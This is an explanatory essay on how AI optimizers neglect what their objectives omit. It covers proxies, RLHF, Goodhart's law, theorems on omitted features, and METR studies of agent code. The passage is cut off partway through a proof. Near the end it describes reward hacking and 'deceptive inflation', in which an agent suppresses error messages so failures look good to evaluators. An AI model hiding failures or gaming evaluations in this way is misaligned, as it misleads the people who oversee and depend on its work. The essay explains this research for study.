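# How optimizing AI systems treat what they cannot measure

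## What does it mean for an AI system to be unable to measure something?

Most modern AI systems are produced by optimization. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions or settings that score highest on some *objective*, the quantity its designers want it to increase. A route planner searches for the path that takes the fewest minutes. A training program adjusts the billions of numbers inside a language model until the model's answers score well. In both cases, the search responds only to what affects the score, so anything else, such as the noise on a residential street, can get better or worse without changing the score.

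Researchers distinguish true utility from a proxy. *True utility* is how good a state of the world is by everything that matters, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can compute it, and people disagree about what belongs in it, so designers optimize a *proxy*, a stand-in for what people care about that someone can write down or measure. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy. Its main example is a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so engineers may train the car to imitate human drivers. A model can then raise its average score by predicting more exactly where in a wide lane a human would drive, while getting worse at handling rare hazards, which barely affect the average. In mathematics the gap can close, because a sound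 proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a valid proof is what the mathematician wanted.

### How a score trains a system

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, regardless of the gas bill. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After much trial and error, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

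The quality of a chatbot's answer is harder to measure than the temperature of a room. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, handles this by training a second model to score answers. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict such judgments. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model toward higher scores. That score is a proxy too. Lambert notes that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use.

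For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, which provides a *verifiable reward*. A script might compare the model's answer with 77, the sum of the primes below 20, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Such checks are less noisy than human opinion, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. For example, code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps like this, so the quality of the proxy matters more as models improve.

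### Four ways to go unmeasured

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to schedule appointments and scores it on the share of slots it fills and the average number of days patients wait.

A woman with diabetes has seen the same doctor for nine years. The agent can see this in the clinic's records, but continuity of care doesn't affect either number in its objective. It books her with whoever is free soonest, and by the end of the year she has explained her history to five doctors.

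After some complaints, the clinic's manager adds a third number, her own rating of how well each booking suits the patient. She bases it on the booking log, which records that a warehouse worker accepted a slot at eleven in the morning but not that he lost half a day's pay to keep it. Had she known, she would have rated the booking lower. The objective now includes convenience, but the manager rates it without seeing how convenient the booking was for the patient. RLHF has the same weakness. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when human evaluators see only part of what happens, training can favour behaviour that looks good to them over behaviour that is good. They mention an early case in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

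Other people never appear in the log. Suppose ten people need an appointment at a clinic this week. Eight get one after five days. The other two need an interpreter and would wait twenty days, which would bring the average wait to eight days. If those two give up at an English-only phone menu, the average is five days, so the clinic's score improves because it lost them. They are *absent people*, whom the system affects without having any record of their outcomes or wishes.

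Two patients want the last slot on Friday, a feverish child with frightened parents and a retired man who has waited a month with a bad hip. The doctors disagree about who should have it. The booking software requires a priority from 1 to 5, so someone types a 3 and a 4, and the booking goes ahead while the doctors still disagree. A value can be unsettled, as it is here, or it can be impossible to express in the form the software requires. The receptionist might explain the whole situation in a notes box and still have no way to turn the explanation into a 3 or a 4. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) calls settings where a single score fails "objective-irreducible", and argues that designers need to ask what the system should optimize in a given context before they ask how to optimize it better.

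These cases need different fixes. Adding a term to the score would protect the diabetic patient's nine-year relationship with one doctor but would not help the people who hung up. The manager would learn about the lost wages from a follow-up call, but neither fix would show who should get Friday's slot.

### Impossible, expensive, or never attempted

People call things unmeasurable for different reasons. *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, has examples of each. Some things may have no adequate measure at all. Nguyen once asked a researcher building AI to make "good art" how the team had defined it for training. The team had used hours of engagement on Netflix. When Nguyen objected, the researchers offered to use any large dataset with a better definition. Nguyen thinks such a dataset is very unlikely ever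 to exist.

Some things can be measured, but not practically on a large scale. Drunk-driving laws, for example, are meant to prevent impaired driving, but people become impaired at different blood-alcohol levels. A careful examiner might judge each driver well, but police cannot repeat that examination at every roadside with consistent results. So the law sets a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08%, which anyone with a breathalyzer can check.

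In other cases, information would be easy to record, but nobody chose to record it. The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to compile death statistics, has separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. It has only two categories for falls in the natural world, "fall from a cliff" and another that covers embankments, haystacks and trees. Nguyen, following the scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, takes this difference as a sign that the people who drew up the categories had urban, industrial life in mind.

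The clinic could add a tick-box for "needs an interpreter" at almost no cost. Phoning every patient after a visit would take staff time, and it may be impossible to put a number on whether the diabetic patient trusts her doctor. The difficulty of measuring something can also change. Leaving a cause of death out of the international statistics was once a choice, but adding it now would be expensive because hundreds of national offices would have to be persuaded to change their forms. AI changes the cost of measurement too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a "measurability gap" as the difference between what AI agents can execute and what humans can verify. Where that gap is wide, agents work in areas that they can measure and optimize cheaply, but where people cannot afford to check the results. On this account, cheaper measurement by machines does not by itself give people better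 oversight.

Nguyen argues more broadly that institutions lose something whenever they produce data that can be used in other contexts. A professor's comments on an essay can take account of what the student was attempting and what the two of them discussed all term. The letter grade leaves all of that out, which is why a law school can average it with the student's other grades. Land measurement lost local detail in the same way. A "hide" was the amount of land that would sustain an average family, so an assessor had to know the soil, the fish and the deer. Distant officials could not check such judgments, and as government centralized, societies tended to switch to acres. The switch increased what the political scientist James C. Scott called *legibility*, the ease with which a central authority can read and count what it governs.

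Machine learning systems inherit these filters with the data. Nguyen cites an example from the ethicists Sina Fazelpour and David Danks, in which algorithms were trained to predict "student success". The administrators who set the targets typically used graduation and drop-out rates rather than, say, students' mental health.

The education commentator Stephen Downes objects that this trade-off holds only for data pooled from many people in many contexts, and that the nuance returns when you look at one person in one context. He is right about a patient's own chart, but his point applies less to the booking agent, whose score is an average over everybody. Language models do weaken one part of Nguyen's case, since a model can read ten thousand free-text notes that no administrator would get through. But as long as the clinic scores only slots and days, the agent gets no credit for acting on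 what the notes contain.

### Goodhart's law

A gap between proxy and true utility might be harmless if nobody optimized the proxy. *Goodhart's law* is the usual reason for expecting trouble when somebody optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Lambert quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

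*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the *extremal* variant, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, the optimizer's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. In the *adversarial* variant, other people with goals of their own exploit the metric, as in the perhaps legendary story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

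Reward models are vulnerable to the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that optimizing against such a model produces longer answers that are no better.

The damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how its error is distributed. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. Then an option that scores 10 has an expected goal value of only 5, but one that scores 20 has an expected goal value of 10, so pursuing a higher score still helps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this result depends on extreme errors being very rare. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the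 goal's, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores go with *lower* goal values. Neither calculation covers a proxy that omits a valued feature altogether, a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed mathematically in 2020.

### Objectives, information and principals

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) sorts misalignment along three axes. The division comes from economics, where a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* who may have other aims or know more than the principal does. The objectives axis concerns whether the formal objective captures the real goal. The information axis concerns whether people can observe and verify what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose interests count, and it separates "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate or use a system, from the "stakeholders" it affects.

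Some of the clinic's problems fit LaCroix's axes. The lost continuity of care belongs on the objectives axis, and the manager's partial view of each booking belongs on the information axis. The people who hung up are harder to place. The information axis deals mostly with what humans cannot see of the machine, but neither the manager nor the agent can see these callers. The principals axis usually deals with opposed interests, and nobody at the clinic need have interests opposed to the callers'. The dispute over Friday's slot does fit the principals axis. A patient who has not yet decided what she wants from her treatment has no obvious place on any of the three.

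The axes are better at showing how one failure contributes to another and who can correct it. In predictive policing, software forecasts crime from past arrests, which track police activity more closely than crime. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the forecasts send more police there. The residents bear the consequences but have the least opportunity to correct the model.

LaCroix also thinks any attempt to measure the gap between a complex goal and its proxy is circular. Designers could use a reliable measure of the gap to build a better proxy, but their problem is that they have no such measure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a partial workaround. They would replace the single proxy with many specific requirements, each with its own test and pass mark, then train the system on some and check it on others it was not trained on. For the clinic, one requirement might cover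 continuity of care and another access for people who need interpreters. These checks can expose failures across the kinds of requirement people have thought to include, but they give no assurance about other kinds. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend.

Does optimization harm what isn't measured, or change it into something a system can count? And can anyone build agents that take into account people and values missing from their scores and data?

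## Does maximizing a partial objective harm what it leaves out?

If the clinic's booking agent damages something its score omits, it is usually because raising the score takes resources that the omitted thing also needs, not because the agent gains anything by upsetting patients. For example, a doctor may keep an hour free for her long-standing patients, but the agent could fill it sooner with somebody else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result, as King Midas did when his food turned to gold.

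Researchers have since worked out conditions under which maximizing a partial objective always, not just often, harms what it leaves out, and further conditions under which people end up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything.

### Trading beauty for happiness

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth imagines a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, whose true utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best achievable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the designers tell an optimizer to maximize happiness alone.

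Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. The optimizer might take this path:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step uses the four spare units to increase happiness and leaves beauty unchanged. After that, increasing happiness requires reducing beauty, and each cut adds less happiness than the one before. Cutting beauty from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 to happiness, but cutting it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08. The optimizer still makes the last cut because it raises the score.

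If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, true utility begins at 4, and the same end point is a slight improvement even though the optimizer has wiped out beauty. However, stopping the optimizer at (4, 2) would have given a true utility of 6.

Neth therefore measures the loss in two ways. Maximizing happiness yields about 2.4 units less true utility than the best attainable state, wherever the world starts. The designers should find and maximize true utility instead if the effort would use up less than that difference. Compared with the starting state, maximizing happiness lowers true utility by 1.75 from (3, 3) but raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2).

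### Why omitted features fall to the bottom

Neth's example is a special case of a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). In that model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and each feature has a lower bound. A state is feasible if its cost C is at or below zero. Cost varies continuously, and both cost and true utility rise whenever any feature rises. The designers can include only J of the L features in the proxy, where J is smaller than L, and the proxy rises with each of those. The optimizer moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible, and it may use any algorithm to do so.

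Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the optimizer has settled on a state where some omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly reduces the cost without changing the score, because the proxy doesn't depend on it. The optimizer can then raise the score by increasing a feature that the proxy includes. Because cost varies continuously, a small enough increase will fit within the budget. So the original state was not the maximum, and at the maximum every omitted feature must be at its lower bound.

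The proof assumes only one thing about an omitted feature, which is that increasing it uses up something the optimizer could use elsewhere. In Neth's version, a feature can be as specific as one person's well-being. If every feature is one person's well-being, the optimizer leaves exactly those people the proxy omits with as little well-being as possible.

Neth points out that the proof also holds when people place no value on what the proxy measures. For example, a school that cares about learning might maximize test scores because the two usually go together. Under a fixed budget, maximizing scores reduces any learning that uses resources without raising scores. This removes the correlation that made scores look like a good proxy.

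### How bad it can get

Driving a feature to its minimum may not matter much, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may not even be suboptimal. Their example of a harmful case is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and page space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every other pair of features as the proxy, and true utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

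Assuming no feature can go below zero, an even split gives each feature 5, for a true utility of 20. Maximizing revenue plus engagement quality instead gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, which lowers true utility to about 14.1.

Their main theorem concerns when such losses can grow without limit. Call optimization *u-costly* if true utility ends up at or below the number u whenever the optimizer brings the proxy to its highest value. (If the proxy only approaches that value again and again without settling, true utility must keep returning to u or below.) The theorem links this to a condition on the world:

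Two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. The second is that, for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L features, and every omitted feature k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the lower bound bₖ is below B.

A set of states is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The condition therefore means, roughly, that any state far enough out in any direction either requires more resources than are available or is worse than u. The set in the theorem ignores the features' lower bounds, which enter only at the end, through B.

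How much harm the optimizer does depends on how low beauty can fall. Neth's world satisfies compactness, because happiness can never exceed about 4.32, so true utility must eventually fall if beauty keeps falling. But from (2, 2) the optimizer does no net harm, because beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall below about −0.26, true utility would end below its starting value of 4. If it could fall to −10, true utility would end at −5.68. Losses could be unlimited only if there were no limit on how low the lower bounds could be.

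So the harm the theorem predicts depends on how much worse an omitted feature could get. If the clinic's agent ends a patient's relationship with her doctor, that relationship can't get any worse, but her health can get much worse, and filling more slots may never make up for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. Compactness holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature, if every feature's sensitivity declines toward zero as the feature grows, and if the cost of an extra unit never drops below some fixed positive amount. The second condition amounts to diminishing returns, a plausible assumption for most things people want.

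### Is compactness the right condition?

Neth thinks compactness is a poor explanation of the damage, partly because compactness can hold even when optimization leaves the world better off, as it does when starting from (2, 2). The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and the actual bounds might not be.

He also objects that compactness fails for any utility function with a worst possible value. If that value is zero, every feasible state has a utility of at least zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded because the cost function places no limit on how far features can fall. But whether a proxy does harm should not depend on whether utility has a lower bound. If we compress the utility x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states, the optimizer still moves from (3, 3) to the same inferior corner.

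Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions that refer to the actual lower bounds. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy drives all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so it can't reach any such state. In the example, the best state has 3.32 units of beauty, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Minimal Balance implies that people miss out on a better outcome, but they might still be better off than if nothing had been done.

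The *Actual Balance* condition holds if some omitted feature is currently above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the current state. When it holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. The condition fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because true utility there is 6 and no feasible state without beauty exceeds 4.25.

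Both conditions still hold after the squeezing that makes compactness fail. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against the current one, so neither requires a meaningful numerical measure of value.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. The first theorem already establishes that the optimizer will minimize the feature, and the condition adds that minimizing it would be worse than the status quo. That leaves the factual question of whether, in a particular case, the proxy omits something whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could offset. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. It might benefit from accepting slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more, but no number of papers would make up for having none that matter. He also appeals to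 Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody built it. The present arrangement of the world may reflect reasons that nobody has measured.

I expect most designers of large systems could name such a feature, but the argument is weaker for narrow systems. A thermostat, for example, can't drive anyone's health to its minimum, no matter what its reward omits.

These results all describe the state that the optimizer approaches in the long run, but not how long it takes to get near it. The model also leaves out uncertainty, rival agents and events that the optimizer doesn't control. If designers change the proxy or stop the optimizer early, it may never reach that state. To predict harm by a particular date, they would need to know how the optimizer searches and how quickly it can change the world.

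### Objectives that mention everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding features to an objective until nothing is missing may not be enough. The paper studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every feature that people care about but may trade one feature for another at the wrong rate.

Their result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the states from which no feature can rise without another falling. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for any state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks it highest. So if people value even one frontier state at some low level η, optimizing some tradeoff proxy would leave them in a state they value at η or below, however the optimizer works. If there is no such state, no tradeoff proxy is guaranteed to do that much damage. In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent runs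 a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Some proxy that rewards both would lead it to buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely.

Neth's two-feature world helps show how wrong a proxy's weights must be to do serious harm. The correct weights on happiness (x) and beauty (y) are equal. With a proxy of 20x + y, the optimizer ends at (4.25, 0), the same point it would reach if the proxy ignored beauty. With 2x + y, it ends at about (3.74, 2.74), where true utility is 6.47 out of a possible 6.64. In this world, overweighting happiness by a factor of two lowers true utility only slightly, while leaving out beauty lowers it a lot. The same error could do more harm in other worlds, since the shape of the frontier determines how far a small error in the weights can move the optimizer.

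A proxy can also match people's values in nearly every state and still fail badly. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent values the first three the same way but gives the crash a 1. A test that samples settings at random would show agreement three times out of four, but an optimizer would choose the crash every time. For worlds with continuous states, Cross and colleagues prove that no such test can exclude every catastrophic proxy, however small the disagreement it permits. They construct such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike to people's real values at the worst state.

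They acknowledge that this construction is not especially natural. Their theorems show that some proxies that pass the test are dangerous, but not how often training would produce such a proxy.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger claim that almost any fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. A humanoid robot that runs an untrained neural network will fall over and lie on the floor. A superintelligent robot that maximizes some arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to increase that function. The danger in their model comes from competence at pursuing the wrong goal, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the outcomes these two robots produce.

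They then find that a designer must supply at least D/p bits of information to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. The term p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. When p is small, any single good outcome the designer describes will probably be out of reach, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

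The difficulty of meeting this requirement depends on the numbers. Suppose true preferences run from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which any designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to be far more demanding. They suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

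The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are related, though, and someone who learns that you dislike one blackout can infer that you dislike nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that come in known groups of equal value, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. They leave a fuller treatment of generalization to later work. A system trained on a large amount of human writing presumably generalizes well beyond such groups, and to that extent the bound doesn't apply to it.

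### Rewarding part of a job

Economists studied a related problem long before reward models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics feared they would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

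In the model, the best bonus for teaching basic skills depends on B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills, which nobody can measure. The fraction is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 2, an extra hour on thinking skills is worth 3, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills. The net benefit is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the bonus should be small. If each extra hour displaced a full hour, the net benefit would be −1, and the school would do better to pay no bonus.

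Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this harm for a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous, and a job done without any care is worthless to the owner. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality would make the contractor put all effort into speed. Under a fixed fee, the contractor will still do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the owner can simply ask for care.

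This depends on the contractor being willing to do some unrewarded work, because otherwise the fixed fee would buy nothing. That willingness is also the main difference between the contractor and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer, which does only what raises its score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that firms behave roughly as the model predicts. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, but a franchisee has a stake in that value. In the electronics industry, how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent ones. Other differences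 between owners and employees could contribute to these patterns.

The model also suggests that an employer can put easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak ones. A clinic could let its agent fill routine slots and leave decisions about long-term patients to a salaried receptionist, provided the agent can't take the appointments the receptionist needs.

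Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. They assume that a trained agent is driven partly by its evaluation and partly by what its designers want. Let w be the true worth of a quality, r the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. The agent then behaves as if a measured quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. With limited total effort, it never puts more than the ideal amount into unmeasured qualities and usually puts in less.

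The resulting harm can be modest. Suppose two qualities are equally important but only one is measured, with w = r = 1 and λ = 1/2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other. Total value is then only about 5% lower than under the ideal even split. As λ approaches 1, the agent puts almost no effort into the unmeasured quality, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

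Wang and Huang argue that the problem worsens as agents acquire more tools. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so do many pairs of tools, because an agent can use each tool correctly on its own and still combine them badly. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 things to check and a hundred tools give 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred.

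Those percentages count every interaction equally, which probably exaggerates the trend. Many pairs of tools hardly interact, and one test of the finished work can catch failures from many combinations. Still, developers who add tools faster than they can check the combinations will probably leave a growing share of the work unevaluated.

### When leaving something out does no harm

The proof that omitted features fall to their lowest values assumes that cutting them saves resources. If cutting a feature saves nothing, the optimizer gains nothing by cutting it, and if cutting it would lower the score, the optimizer scores higher by keeping it. A booking agent scored on filled slots might start sending reminders in patients' own languages, because people who understand a reminder are more likely to turn up. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also includes this case. If teaching basic skills makes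 it easier to teach thinking skills, the fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is negative, and the school should offer a larger bonus for basic skills than it otherwise would.

An omitted feature may also be worth less than what replaces it. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of x uses as much of the budget as a unit of y, but people value y twice as much, so they would also put the whole budget into y. The optimizer reduces x to its minimum and reaches the best possible state.

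The correlation between a proxy and a goal can also weaken without causing harm. When the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, selecting for higher scores can keep improving the goal, yet Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the correlation among the top-scoring options still shrinks toward zero. Those options are all good, but their scores are too similar to show which is best. In another example, the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low, and selecting for the proxy drives the goal toward its minimum. Because a correlation in past data doesn't reveal which case applies, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the same selection pressures and interventions that it will guide.

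Spare resources protect omitted features for a while. From (3, 3), the optimizer can raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty. If the designers had only asked for a happiness of 3.5, the optimizer could have reached it using spare resources alone, though that objective would not have prevented it from reducing beauty anyway. An optimizer may also be too weak to do much damage. Neth notes that events outside the optimizer's control could keep omitted features above their minimum, but he thinks it unwise to count on that.

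A small amount of optimization can help even when a larger amount does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivity, and the optimizer doesn't waste resources, then any increase in the proxy near the starting point also increases true utility. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call "Goldilocks' law". They penalize an agent for departing from a harmless default policy, so a heavier penalty means less optimization. If some of the available default policies are better than others, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences can be enough to construct a proxy that, when optimized to the right degree, leads to better results than the default.

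That level is hard to find. In Neth's world, the right amount of optimization from (3, 3) is 0.58 units of happiness, but the designers can't measure beauty, and happiness keeps rising past that point just as it did before.

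## Do language models neglect what their training signal cannot see?

Unlike the designers in Neth's example, researchers who study language models can take a model that scores well on a measure that is easy to apply and then, with more effort, check a quality that the measure leaves out.

The omitted quality might fall as the score rises, as the theorem about omitted features predicts when the two compete for resources. Or it might stay the same or improve more slowly than the score. In that case the score overstates how good the model is, but training hasn't made the model worse.

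*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The scores the smaller models gave kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. In a related result from 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers more convincing to human judges with limited time, but not correct more often.

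### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests can show whether a program gives the right outputs, but a software project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept, also want readable code, documentation and new tests that will catch future mistakes.

In August 2025, the evaluation group METR compared the two standards by giving an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a passing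 submission, about a third of the time the original task took.

Apart from errors in core functionality, these faults were about as common in the submissions that passed as in the eleven that failed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that passing the tests is weak evidence about the qualities they don't cover.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes to address problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

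METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Adjusted approval averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to the style of some, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests also missed functional faults that they were supposed to catch.

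The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. Newer models may also do better. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark that the company Cognition published in June 2026 to test whether maintainers would accept a model's code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest problems. That score alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from neglected quality rather than the difficulty of the problems.

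Tests may also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI notes, developers often write them to validate one particular change. METR looked for such cases in 27 of its problems and found one. Models may also have seen the benchmark's answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". But a model that remembered the accepted solution would probably satisfy the maintainers too, so contamination could narrow the gap as easily as widen it.

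METR didn't train any of these models, so neither study shows that rewarding test results caused the gap. To show that, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training.

### What evaluators cannot see

When people score a model, its behaviour can affect how much they see. Lang and colleagues analyse an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, such as what a log file records, and has to guess the rest. They rate the model's behaviour by how good it probably was. Standard RLHF treats that rating as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the model learns to do what looks good to the evaluator.

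Suppose an agent tries to install some software, and the user values a failed installation at −5 points and no attempt at 0. The agent can hide a failure by suppressing the error message. A user who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never attempted the installation. The user therefore rates the hidden failure at −0.5 instead of −5, and training favours hiding it. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

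A more suspicious user would give the agent less reason to hide errors, but might also underrate good work that leaves no trace, by assuming that a lack of log messages means the agent did nothing. The agent would then learn to display its effort even when doing so makes the result worse, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

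Their main theorem says that if the behaviour that looks best isn't the behaviour that is best, it must involve at least one of these two faults. The proof is short. Let J be how good a way of behaving is on average and J_obs how good it looks. The difference between them comes from the evaluator's mistakes:

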